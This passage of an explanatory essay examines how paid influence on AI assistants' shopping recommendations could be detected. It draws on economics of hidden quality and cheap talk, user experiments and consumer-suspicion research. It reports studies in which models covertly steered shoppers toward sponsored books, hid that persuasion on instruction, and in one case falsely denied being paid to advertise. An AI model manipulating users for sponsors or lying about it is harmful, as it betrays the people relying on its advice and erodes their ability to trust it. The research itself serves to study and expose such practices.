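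Later work has found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three forecasting models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how much models' errors would overlap in shopping, because they offer a few tempting wrong answers and a shop has hundreds of products. Even so, the six models Malthouse and colleagues tested, from three companies, put the same five brands of cordless drill in every list.

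Because honest assistants can make the same mistakes, agreement between two assistants is mild evidence against payment to only one provider. Suppose that when one honest assistant makes an odd recommendation, another makes the same one 60% of the time. If a sponsor has paid only the first provider, the second assistant makes that recommendation at its usual rate of 20%. Agreement then lowers the suspicion of payment from 14% back to 5%, because a shared mistake explains it better, while disagreement raises the suspicion to 24%. Agreement does not show whether the vacuum is any good, and it does not rule out an outsider who planted text on web pages that both assistants read.

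### Do the errors favour anyone?

Another approach is to check whom the errors favour. Honest mistakes about battery life should sometimes flatter Brand A and sometimes a rival, while paid ones should favour whoever paid. If flattering and unflattering errors about Brand A were equally likely, the chance of ten flattering ones in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

Honest errors can consistently favour the same brands. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that models recall names in proportion to how often those names appeared in the training text. Famous brands therefore have an advantage. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that models disproportionately associate global brands with positive attributes. In Monaco and colleagues' data, the engines mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times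 as often as the average brand. Web search did not change this advantage.

Some of those brands may simply be better, so the same researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They asked four models to rank five real product pages and changed only the brand and product names on one page. When they replaced the real names with invented ones, that page's average rank worsened from 3.21 to 3.65.

Malthouse and colleagues seem to contradict this, as they report only limited evidence that models favour popular brands. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams defined popularity. Malthouse and colleagues used surveys to measure how readily a brand comes to mind, whereas Monaco and colleagues counted Google searches for the brand's name. When Malthouse and colleagues looked at search interest, it was their best predictor of a prominent recommendation. Advertising spending added almost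 nothing once they accounted for the other measures. A brand that people look up often is thus likely to do well with or without a deal.

The direction test works better when the favoured product is visibly worse. Chu and Hou also ran direct comparisons in which the unknown brand had the better specifications, and the models chose the famous one only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time. A rating advantage of about 0.075 stars was enough for the unknown brand to win half the time. So if an assistant has both sets of specifications and keeps choosing the worse product, fame is a poor explanation. If we use 3% instead of 20% in the earlier calculation, a single such answer raises the probability of paid influence from 5% to 51%. That figure relies on a rate measured in small, cheap models choosing skincare, and ordinary users seldom supply two tidy lists of specifications. But it does show that answers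 favouring a visibly worse product deserve more attention than other odd answers.

Even then, the direction indicates who benefits but not whether they paid. When Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added made-up claims of clinical evidence to the unknown brand's description, that brand beat the famous one 73% of the time. The claims probably caused most of this effect, since Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a page without altering its facts moved it by only 0.02 places. A seller could write such a description without paying the provider.

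### What hundreds of answers could show

With enough answers and something to compare them with, a tester can detect quite small slants. To tell whether a brand's share of recommendations has changed from p to q, the tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

answers in each group. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of noticing one that is.

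Telling a mention rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 answers per group, and telling 20% from 22% takes about 6,500. Malthouse and colleagues collected forty answers from each model in each category. Groups of that size would reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the rate reached about 48%. A sponsor could keep the rate well below that and still profit. If 100 million people asked for a recommendation, an increase of two percentage points would mean two million extra mentions.

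A company could collect 13,000 answers in an afternoon. It is harder to get a second group to compare them with, because those answers have to come from the same assistant without the suspected payment. Qiu and Mei point out that even a user who recognises a paid mention cannot see which product would have appeared in its place.

The missing baseline is the answer the same assistant would have given without paid influence, and each substitute for it is flawed. Last month's answers may come from an older version of the model. Another company's ad-free assistant was trained on different text. The same company's ad-free subscription may run a different model, or its answers may have the same slant.

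Comparing the answer with a friend's doesn't reveal the cause either, because a few words about the buyer can change the result. When Malthouse and colleagues asked only for a cordless drill, Craftsman never appeared. When the request described a particular buyer and what they needed the drill for, without naming any brand, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists. When it used phrases from Craftsman's marketing, the brand appeared in 81%. An assistant that remembers a user's past conversations has a lot of this context, which an outside tester lacks.

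Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often an assistant recommends a brand, but without a baseline, the tester can't tell whether payment changed that rate. For example, they might find that Brand A appears in 31% of recommendations, to within a percentage point, and still not know whether it would have appeared in 22% or 31% if nobody had paid.

### Advice whose quality stays hidden

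Economists have studied the same difficulty in repair shops and on used-car lots. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for things whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compare them with two more familiar kinds, goods that a buyer can inspect before buying, such as clothes, and goods that a buyer can judge by using them, such as wine. A car owner may never find out whether a repair was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry, after settling the bill, that they paid for something they didn't need.

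A dog owner who buys a vacuum on an assistant's recommendation will know after a month whether it picks up hair, but still won't know whether the assistant passed over a better machine, or why. Complaints will therefore expose a sponsor whose product is terrible much sooner than one whose product is second best.

Hidden quality can also damage the honest side of a market. In Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), only a used car's owner knows its quality. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners sell only if the price is at least their car's quality. At a price of 1, the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to 1 and average ½. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so the average car on offer is worth ¾ to them, and they won't pay 1. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

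If users can't tell slanted advice from unslanted advice, they have little reason to pay more for the unslanted kind, and a provider that turns sponsors away earns less. The financial reward for independence could therefore disappear, even though assistants themselves are not about to, since most people use them for free and ChatGPT's audience is still very large. Akerlof counted the honest business driven out of a market as part of the cost of dishonesty.

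Akerlof also listed institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. Both work well for a vacuum that breaks but badly for a promise of independent advice, because the customer can't tell when the provider has broken that promise.

### "We were not paid"

A dishonest provider can say that nobody paid for a recommendation as easily as an honest one can, and in the same words.

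Economists call such statements, which the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check, cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much information they can carry when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different. In a standard example, a product's quality lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an accurate estimate, and the speaker wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high. The listener would not believe an exact figure, expecting it to be exaggerated. The speaker can credibly send at most two messages, in effect "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the listener to estimate 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows the quality is exactly 0.3 would like the listener to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so the speaker gains nothing by switching messages. If the speaker wants the estimate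 to be 0.25 or more too high, the messages convey no information.

Every provider wants users to believe that nobody paid for an answer, whether or not somebody did. If all providers would issue the same denial, a user who thought there was a 14% chance of payment before hearing it should still think so afterward. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) count this as a further harm of dishonesty, because honest sellers can no longer convince buyers with plain statements. OpenAI's staff had this problem when they denied any "financial component" in ChatGPT's app suggestions, since outsiders would have expected the same denial either way.

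A denial is stronger evidence when lying carries a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, with models of verifiable information, in which people can keep quiet but cannot lie. A statement signed under threat of a fine falls between the two. If every honest provider would sign it and only half of the paid ones would risk it, a signature would lower the probability that the provider is paid from 14% to about 7%.

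Reputation also discourages lying, since a provider could lose paying subscribers if it were caught selling its recommendations, but it may not be caught. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies people whose inside information about financial markets is sometimes wrong. Because an honest insider also makes bad predictions, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". An assistant's everyday mistakes make paid influence hard to detect in the same way.

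Worrying about reputation can make advice worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a model in which the wish to look good now destroys all the value of the relationship. For instance, an honest provider might not recommend an advertiser's vacuum to a user for whom it is the best choice, because the recommendation would look paid for. The paper also shows that such losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run goals, a condition that may fit a loyal subscriber better than someone who asks only one question.

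Fines have a different weakness because they can fall on honest providers. Suppose an authority tests the assistants of 1,000 providers, 50 of which take money to slant answers. If its test catches 80% of the dishonest providers and wrongly condemns 5% of the honest ones, it will fine 40 dishonest providers and about 48 honest ones. In Drugov and Troya-Martinez's model, a lower standard of proof discourages bias but punishes more honest sellers. Collecting more evidence reduces both bias and wrongful punishment, but it costs money.

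Whether a fine deters a provider also depends on the chance of detection. If a sponsor offers $10 million and the fine is $50 million, a provider that cares only about money will take the deal and deny it as long as the chance of getting caught is below 20%. When the slant is small, the answers alone are unlikely to raise the chance that high, but an invoice or a former employee could.

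## Paid influence that users do not notice

Users read every answer an assistant gives them, so they have more chances than any auditor to notice a paid slant. Measuring how often they notice it requires an experiment, because only someone who planted the influence can tell who missed it. An experimenter can also choose the sponsors at random, which provides a baseline that everyday use lacks.

### A bookshop with random sponsors

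In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people in the US choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. All of them read e-books regularly and expected to receive the one they picked. Some used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

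Each time the assistant searched, it received the five closest matches, one of which was chosen at random to be the sponsored book. On the search page, two of every ten books were sponsored. Fame and quality did not affect the draw, so uninfluenced shoppers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The researchers compared five groups. In the search group, sponsored books appeared at the top of each page. One chat group saw a row of books with the sponsored one first and a neutral description of each. In the persuasion group, the system prompt also told the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books and never to disclose that it was doing so. A fourth group faced the same persuasion but was warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. For the last group, the prompt told the assistant to hide its persuasion so that nobody would notice a bias.

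| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Of the books those people named, share sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

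A good position on the page had little effect. The search group's 22.4% could easily be chance, and the first chat group's 26.8% was not reliably higher than that. Persuasion raised the share to 61.2%. Salvi and colleagues correctly describe this as nearly triple the search rate, but the fairer comparison is with the first chat group, which had the same interface and no persuasion. That gap is still 34 percentage points.

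All five models could do it, with the share in the persuasion group ranging from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. With about 80 shoppers per model, though, the differences could be due to chance. Anthropic's promise to keep advertisers out of Claude's answers did not apply, because the researchers wrote the system prompt themselves, as a shop building on the model could.

### What the detection score measures

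After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the assistant seemed to favour. A person's detection score was the share of those picks that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The persuasion group's 17.9% is the product of two rates. Only 22.3% of the group reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored, so people who sensed the persuasion could usually tell what it was promoting. In the search group, the few who reported bias did little better than chance, since 24.4% of their picks were sponsored and random picks would have given 20%.

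Some people who noticed nothing may also have been unmoved, so a low score doesn't mean that everyone else was fooled. But the averages do set a minimum for how many people were moved without reporting bias. Compared with the plain chat, persuasion moved at least 34% of the group to a sponsored book. Even if everyone who reported bias was among the people moved, another 12% of the group changed their choice without reporting any. The real figure is probably a good deal higher, because nearly 11% reported bias in the plain chat too, where there was no persuasion to notice.

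Concealed persuasion moved about 14% of its group, and 14.6% of the group reported bias, so the same calculation gives no minimum here. But the rate of reported bias was not statistically different from the rate in the two groups without persuasion, so most of those reports may have had little to do with the assistant's behavior.

The question's wording matters most in the labelled group. Participants in this group had read a warning that the assistant would promote some products and were shown the labels, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some must have missed the labels. Others may have seen them but not considered a disclosed promotion to be "bias". Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but did not connect it to the assistant's arguments. The 35.1% score is therefore a poor estimate of how many people knew that a book was sponsored.

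### Praise, caveats and short descriptions

To find out how the assistants persuaded people, the researchers checked the assistants' book descriptions for eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. Three language models labeled the descriptions from 1,207 conversations, and a technique counted only when all three detected it. Their labels agreed well with those of two human coders on a sample of 75 descriptions.

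Praise was the most common technique. In the persuasion group, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language about sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than about unsponsored ones, and they tied sponsored books to the shopper's tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

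Cool treatment of the unsponsored books was the best predictor of a sale. Shoppers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model added caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one than when it treated them equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and 12 points for personal appeals. Praise did not predict sales, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it. These are only correlations, because the models decided when to use each technique and may have used them more with shoppers who were already leaning towards the sponsored book.

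Honest assistants also give caveats and short descriptions. The researchers' instructions for the sorting give "some readers found the pacing slow" as an example of a discouraging caveat, and a careful assistant might write the same about a slow book. A one-line description may mean only that the model knows little about the title. Someone paid to sell the dog owner a particular vacuum could have the assistant mention that each rival is "a bit loud for some owners", and every remark might be true. Salvi and colleagues could identify the pattern because they knew which books the draw had picked and could compare hundreds of conversations.

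Outright falsehoods were rare. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if the catalogue showed it to be false, such as an inflated rating or the wrong genre, and fabricated praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. The models' ordinary mistakes should affect both groups alike, so they largely cancel out in this comparison. Claims that the catalogue could neither confirm nor refute were much more common. Assistants wrote that critics admired a book, or made a similar claim, 43 points more often when the book was sponsored, so a shopper who checked the facts would have caught few of the paid recommendations.

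When told to hide their persuasion, the models mainly stopped neglecting the rival books. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the extra length of sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29. The gap in caveats shrank less, from 55 points to 38. Concealment halved the influence, from 41 points above the 20% expected by chance to 21 points above it, and roughly halved the detection score. This fits the economists' argument that a payer's influence can pass for honest error only if the payer settles for less of it, but the hidden persuasion still doubled the sponsored books' share compared with chance.

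### Cheap books and a single session

The books cost $7.40 on average, and participants spent none of their own money. Before explaining the experiment, the researchers let everyone choose between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the assistants had "generated genuine conviction", since persuaded shoppers valued their books about as much as other participants did. Participants in all groups were also about equally confident that their book suited them. But 62% of the persuasion group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so many of the choices the assistant changed were ones people didn't care about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests shopping agents without human participants,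 describes the result more cautiously, as no significant decline in this one measure.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion group, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the about 152 people who had kept it the first time, 26 now took the cash, while 5 people switched from the cash to the book. Most of those who had kept their book therefore still wanted it after learning about the persuasion. In the search group, the share hardly changed.

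It is less surprising that shoppers did not switch when you consider that the sponsored book was picked at random from five close matches to their request, so it was usually about as suitable as the others. A real sponsor might have a worse product, which would do more harm and perhaps raise more suspicion. Or it might pay only for conversations where its product fits, which Salvi and colleagues expect would make persuasion even more effective.

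Labelled and unlabelled persuasion were tested in separate studies, which weakens the comparison between them. The unlabelled group took part from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the labelled and concealed groups took part two weeks later. Both studies used the same recruitment rules, but their participants may have differed in ways that random assignment within a single study would have evened out. The label's apparent effect, a drop of 5.7 points, is also imprecise. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise. This rules out the label protecting nearly everyone, but it could still be moderately useful.

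Each participant in the experiment had only one conversation with the assistant. A person who buys from the same assistant every month might learn to distrust it after a few disappointing books, or might trust it more. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed a check that a careful buyer would make before an expensive purchase.

### Ads inside meal plans and cover letters

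An earlier experiment studied people who were not shopping and had less reason to expect a sales pitch. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and had 179 participants use it for about half an hour on ordinary tasks, such as writing a story, a meal plan or a cover letter. They told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group saw no ads. For the other two, the system identified the topic of the conversation, picked one of ten relevant products at random and had the model work it into the reply. One of these two groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5, both far weaker than current models.

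Most participants noticed the products but did not recognise them as advertising. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of those who got ads noticed products or brands in the replies. One participant who noticed Coursera and LinkedIn thought the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. This was a sensible guess, because models without sponsors also favour famous names, but it was wrong, and the participant could not have learned that from the reply.

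About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and very few opened it. The 2024 paper gives the number who did as four in one place and three in another, while the slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues), give two. More people, roughly 18, asked the chatbot itself. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. The chatbot denied it, and the participant later wrote, "It LIED to me."

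Participants rated the chatbot before anyone mentioned advertising. With GPT-4o, the version with unlabelled ads scored highest for helpfulness, credibility, convincingness and relevance. Some participants mistook the product links for references, and one remarked that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The version with labelled ads scored lower than the unlabelled one but still beat the ad-free version on helpfulness and credibility. Only about 30 people used each version, so the exact order could be due to chance. The ratings are still striking because the version with ads did worse in every category when Tang and colleagues had a language model grade the replies on a standard set of tasks.

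GPT-3.5, the weaker model, advertised more clumsily than GPT-4o. It often kept pushing a product after the user had asked it to stop, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson". GPT-4o tended to drop the ad and help. If this pattern holds, paid mentions will become harder to notice as models improve, but two old models are weak evidence for a trend.

Opinions became more negative once the survey raised advertising. Participants called ads inside answers manipulative and intrusive, and some who had found the disclosure felt angry or tricked. Asked about drawbacks, 53 participants named worse answers, 39 named bias and 26 named manipulation. These counts include people from the ad-free group, who were judging the idea rather than their own experience. One complaint concerned a teacher's cover letter, in which the chatbot had written a sentence about using Canva, a design program,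 to make classroom materials. If the teacher had sent the letter, they would have been advertising Canva to an employer.

A provider that relied only on its users' ratings would thus learn to hide its ads. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *LLMAdBench*. They placed the same ad at four different points in 258 assistant conversations and had people compare the versions in pairs. People tended to prefer placements that made the ad harder to see. When the ad was labelled, they preferred it nearer the end of the answer. The participants knew they were judging ads, so the study measures their preferences and can't show how many would have noticed an ad unprompted.

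### Readers of sponsored news

Newspapers sold native advertising, which is made to look like the articles around it, long before chatbots existed. The best-known figure for how many readers recognise it comes from Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*. In early 2017 they showed a representative sample of 800 US adults an article about mobile banking on a page made to look like Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. The page shown to 738 of them labelled the article as sponsored material from Bank of America, though the label's wording and size varied. Only 9% of these readers recognised the article as advertising.

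The label's wording and design affected how many readers recognised the ad, but recognition stayed low. It was 3.4% with "partner content", 9.8% with "sponsored content", and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" followed by the sponsor's name. Recognition was 11.0% with large type on a red background and 5.5% with small grey type. Younger and better-educated readers recognised the ad more often than others. These results are consistent with earlier experiments, which often found recognition below 20%. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* gives the typical figure as fewer than one in four.

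The 9% may be somewhat too low. The researchers asked whether there was any advertising on the page, and 48% of all participants said yes. They then asked those people where it was, and counted only answers that pointed to the article or the whole page. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean banners and so not mentioned an article they knew to be sponsored.

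In the labelled conditions of the three experiments, about 9% of news readers recognised the ad, 40% of book shoppers reported bias, and about half of Tang and colleagues' participants noticed the "Sponsored" link. These differences may be due more to the questions than to whether people saw the ad in a newspaper or a chat, because the questions became easier in the same order. The news readers had to point to the ad themselves, the shoppers had to answer yes or no about bias after a warning, and Tang and colleagues asked directly about the icon.

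Recognising an ad may also protect people less than one would hope. In a companion article about the same 738 news readers, Amazeen and Wojdynski found that those who recognised the ad mentally argued against it more. That suggests recognition helps people resist, but these readers were also better educated and might have been more critical of any article. The bookshop experiment varied the disclosure itself. With the warning and labels, the share of people reporting bias was 18 points higher than with plain persuasion, but the share choosing a sponsored book was only about 6 points lower.

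*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, May 2026) advises users to look for faint disclosure text, watch for abrupt changes of tone, and ask whether a brand is well known, since an obscure one is more likely to be an ad. The first two tips would catch careless advertising, but half the participants in Tang and Shin's study missed the disclosure, and a model told to be subtle can avoid the change of tone. The third would have missed LinkedIn, Coursera and Canva, well-known brands that the study's chatbot was promoting. It would also lead users to suspect a little-known vacuum that an assistant recommended only because it was good with dog hair.

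## Suspicion of payment where there was none

A user who believes somebody paid for the recommendation of that little-known vacuum, when nobody did, makes the opposite mistake from the shoppers who missed a sponsored book. Such a false suspicion is hard to identify outside a laboratory, because someone has to establish that there was no payment. The people who complained about ChatGPT's Target and Peloton suggestions or Copilot's Raycast tip may have been wrong about the money, but much of the evidence for that is the companies' own statements.

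Researchers have mostly studied false suspicion in shops and in reactions to advertisements, where they could script the sales pitch themselves. They know much less about false suspicion of AI assistants.

### How people come to look for a motive

Panigyraki, Polyportis and Kyriakopoulos (2024), in *On the curvilinear effect of suspicion on consumer judgement suspension*, adopt the psychologist Steven Fein's definition of suspicious people as those who "actively entertain multiple, plausible rival hypotheses" about someone's motives or sincerity. A dog owner who wonders whether an assistant put a vacuum first because it is good or because its maker paid is suspicious in this sense. An owner who has already decided that the maker paid is distrustful instead. Panigyraki and Polyportis (2024), in *Effects of consumer suspicion*, make the same distinction, describing suspicion as a state that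 sends people looking for information and distrust as a judgement. Being suspicious in Fein's sense is therefore not a mistake unless the user goes on to conclude that someone paid when nobody did.

People need some idea of how sales pitches work before they can suspect one. Friestad and Wright (1994) called this persuasion knowledge, and their persuasion knowledge model describes how people use it. People form theories, over years of dealing with advertisers and salespeople, about what sellers want, which tactics they use and which tactics are fair. They use those theories to decide how to respond when part of a message looks like a tactic. For example, a shopper may take "only two left" as useful information about stock until it starts to look like pressure.

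Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, note that using persuasion knowledge usually involves suspicion and lowers people's opinion of the brand, but it doesn't always. In research described by Kellogg Insight (2017), customers found some tactics manipulative but considered others, such as citing a third party's ranking, legitimate and informative.

Looking for motives also takes attention. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared shoppers dealing with a salesperson to people who only watched. The onlookers, who had attention to spare, were more suspicious and found the salesperson less sincere. When the sales motive was obvious, the busy shoppers noticed it too. If this carries over to AI, someone studying a screenshot of a chat will suspect payment more readily than the person who had the chat while trying to encrypt a disk.

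A person's frame of mind matters most when the message is ambiguous. Kirmani and Zhu showed 129 students an ad for a camera called Calan. Some had first listed their duties, which makes people more cautious, and the others had listed their hopes. One version of the ad cited a study by Consumer Reports, an independent product tester, in which Calan took better pictures than an unnamed "leading brand". The cautious students rated Calan 3.23 out of 7 and the others rated it 4.41. When the ad named the rival brands, both groups rated Calan at about 4.3, and when the ad said Calan's maker had run the study, both rated it at about 3.

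Only about 20 students from each group saw each version, so the exact gap is uncertain. But an odd answer from an assistant is similarly ambiguous, since either error or payment could explain it. Two users might disagree about such an answer only because one felt more cautious that day.

### Compliments from a sunglasses clerk

Suspicion can persist when the reason for it has gone. In *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007), Main, Dahl and Darke studied 102 students who bought sunglasses at a campus kiosk. According to Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006), the clerk told some students that the glasses suited them before they paid, told others after they paid, and only chatted with the rest. The students then rated how trustworthy the clerk was.

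Buyers trusted a clerk less if the clerk complimented them after the sale than if there was no compliment, even though the compliment could no longer win the clerk anything from that purchase. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004) had found that people who only read about such a scene made some allowance for the timing, but not enough. Buyers in a real shop made even less. A critical remark from the clerk before the compliment helped only slightly.

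Researchers call this the sinister attribution error, a term from Kramer's 1994 paper on exaggerated distrust in groups and organisations, *Sinister Attribution Error*. "Error" may be a little harsh for the sunglasses buyers. Some wariness was reasonable, because a clerk might compliment a customer who has already paid in order to prevent a return or encourage another visit. The students also rated the clerk's trustworthiness, which is vaguer than whether somebody had paid for the compliment. And not everyone becomes warier after a purchase. *Rose-colored glasses* (Wilson and Darke, 2012) found that people who believed in a just world trusted salespeople more than others did, but only after buying something.

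It is also unclear how far results about clerks apply to assistants. A shopper can see the person who will profit from the sale, but any motive behind an assistant's answer belongs to a company the user never meets. Users might therefore suspect an assistant less than a clerk. They might also apply their opinion of technology companies to everything it writes. Panigyraki and Polyportis reviewed 24 articles on consumer suspicion and found that most were about human sellers and only a handful about brands or products. They listed AI and chatbots as subjects for future research.

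### How distrust spreads to honest companies

Users may suspect an honest provider because another company deceived them earlier. In *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), Darke and Ritchie showed people a deceptive advertisement, then measured their responses to other ads. The distrust spread to other advertisers, including ones in different regions that sold different products and made different kinds of claims. It affected even advertisers with superior products. Ray reports in *Suspicious minds* that the effect persisted for ads people saw 24 hours later.

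Darke and Ritchie attribute this to defensive stereotyping, in which one deception reminds people of everything they dislike about advertising. If a company were caught selling its assistant's answers, users might start to suspect ad-free assistants too. But these experiments used ordinary ads, which people already have a low opinion of. Many people have no settled opinion of AI answers, so the distrust might stay with the guilty company or spread to the whole technology.

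People may become distrustful even without being deceived. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) reports that products that fell short of expectations also made consumers distrust unrelated companies. An assistant that overstates a vacuum's battery life by mistake could therefore make its user doubt sound advice from another assistant, although the study did not test AI answers.

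### What users suspect of AI answers

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people from a London university use Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser. The participants looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out, and the researchers asked them why they thought Copilot had chosen its information and links.

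Participants often suggested that advertisers might have paid for a link to appear, usually when they could not explain an unexpected result. They were applying habits learned on Google and social media. One did not know whether websites could pay for a place in Copilot's answers but said, "I wouldn't be surprised." This fits Fein's sense of suspicion fairly well, since the participant had a rival explanation in mind but had not settled on it.

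They were more relaxed about links to Microsoft's own sites. Many assumed that Copilot would favour those sites, and one called it "just basic business". So people may react strongly to paid influence and only mildly to self-preferencing, even when both lead to a worse source.

When Copilot failed to give participants what they wanted, they also frequently blamed their own prompts rather than the company. Users who do this won't wrongly accuse anyone of taking money, but they also won't notice when a sponsor has influenced an answer.

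In one interview, a participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and it cited a page about "Sage & Thyme", a training course on how to talk to people in distress. The participant at first assumed the page was reliable because it appeared to come from the health service. After reading it, the participant wondered whether the answer was true, but not whether somebody had paid for the link. It was sensible not to suspect payment, because confusing a herb with an acronym is a typical honest error and it's hard to see who would gain from it.

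The study had only 20 participants, 17 of them women and most of them young, so it can't show how common any of these reactions is. The researchers also asked participants why Copilot had chosen particular websites, which may have led them to think about motives they would otherwise have ignored. Nobody checked whether any link was paid for, so the study doesn't show whether the suspicions were false.

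Larger surveys are available, but their results depend heavily on the question:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SearchTides, March 2026 | 1,001 US adults | Seven in ten think Google's AI results favour advertisers and large brands |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | 32% trust AI to make unbiased decisions; 47% trust it to give accurate information |
| Survey reported by MediaPost | People in the UK and US | 46% think AI services are unbiased and objective; about a quarter think the opposite |

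The figure of seven in ten comes from a press release, thedam.fm's *Most Americans Think Google's AI Is Biased* (2026), by a company that helps brands get AI systems to recommend them. The same release reports that only 10% considered Google's AI neutral and counts the other 90% as some form of yes, so its numbers don't quite agree. The survey question is a bigger problem, because it combined advertisers with large brands. Models favour famous brands even without a sponsor, so a respondent could correctly answer yes without suspecting any payment.

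YouGov's poll (2026) is more useful because it asked about accuracy and bias separately. More people trusted AI to be accurate than to be unbiased, which suggests that some expect the facts to be right and still worry about slant. But respondents might have taken "bias" to mean political or racial bias. The more favourable result in MediaPost's *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management* came from a question about whether AI services are objective.

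Other widely quoted figures are about hypothetical or planned advertising. According to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*, 63% of 1,085 US adults said in January 2026 that ads in AI search results would lower their trust in those results. In Athens CEO's *75% of Americans Say They Would Lose Trust in AI Shopping* (2026), three quarters of respondents would trust shopping agents less if brands' money swayed the recommendations. It is sensible to trust advice less if money has swayed it, and these answers do not show whether respondents think this is happening now.

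People who expect advertising can also turn out to be right. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, 56.3% of whom expected ads in AI responses within a year. OpenAI began showing ads beneath ChatGPT's answers ten months later.

None of these surveys measures false suspicion, which would require showing people answers that nobody had influenced and asking whether somebody had paid for them. The bookshop experiment came close, since 10.7% of the people who talked to an assistant with no instruction to persuade reported bias. But the sponsored book came first in the row, so a few of them may have noticed real bias.

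In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Over half had encountered oversimplified answers, and 42% had encountered outdated ones. Participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible, and users to a lesser extent. But a person can hold a company responsible for a mistake without thinking it was deliberate. The survey's fixed list of types of misleading answer did not include paid ones, so it could not show how many people suspected a sponsor.

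### When the company denies it

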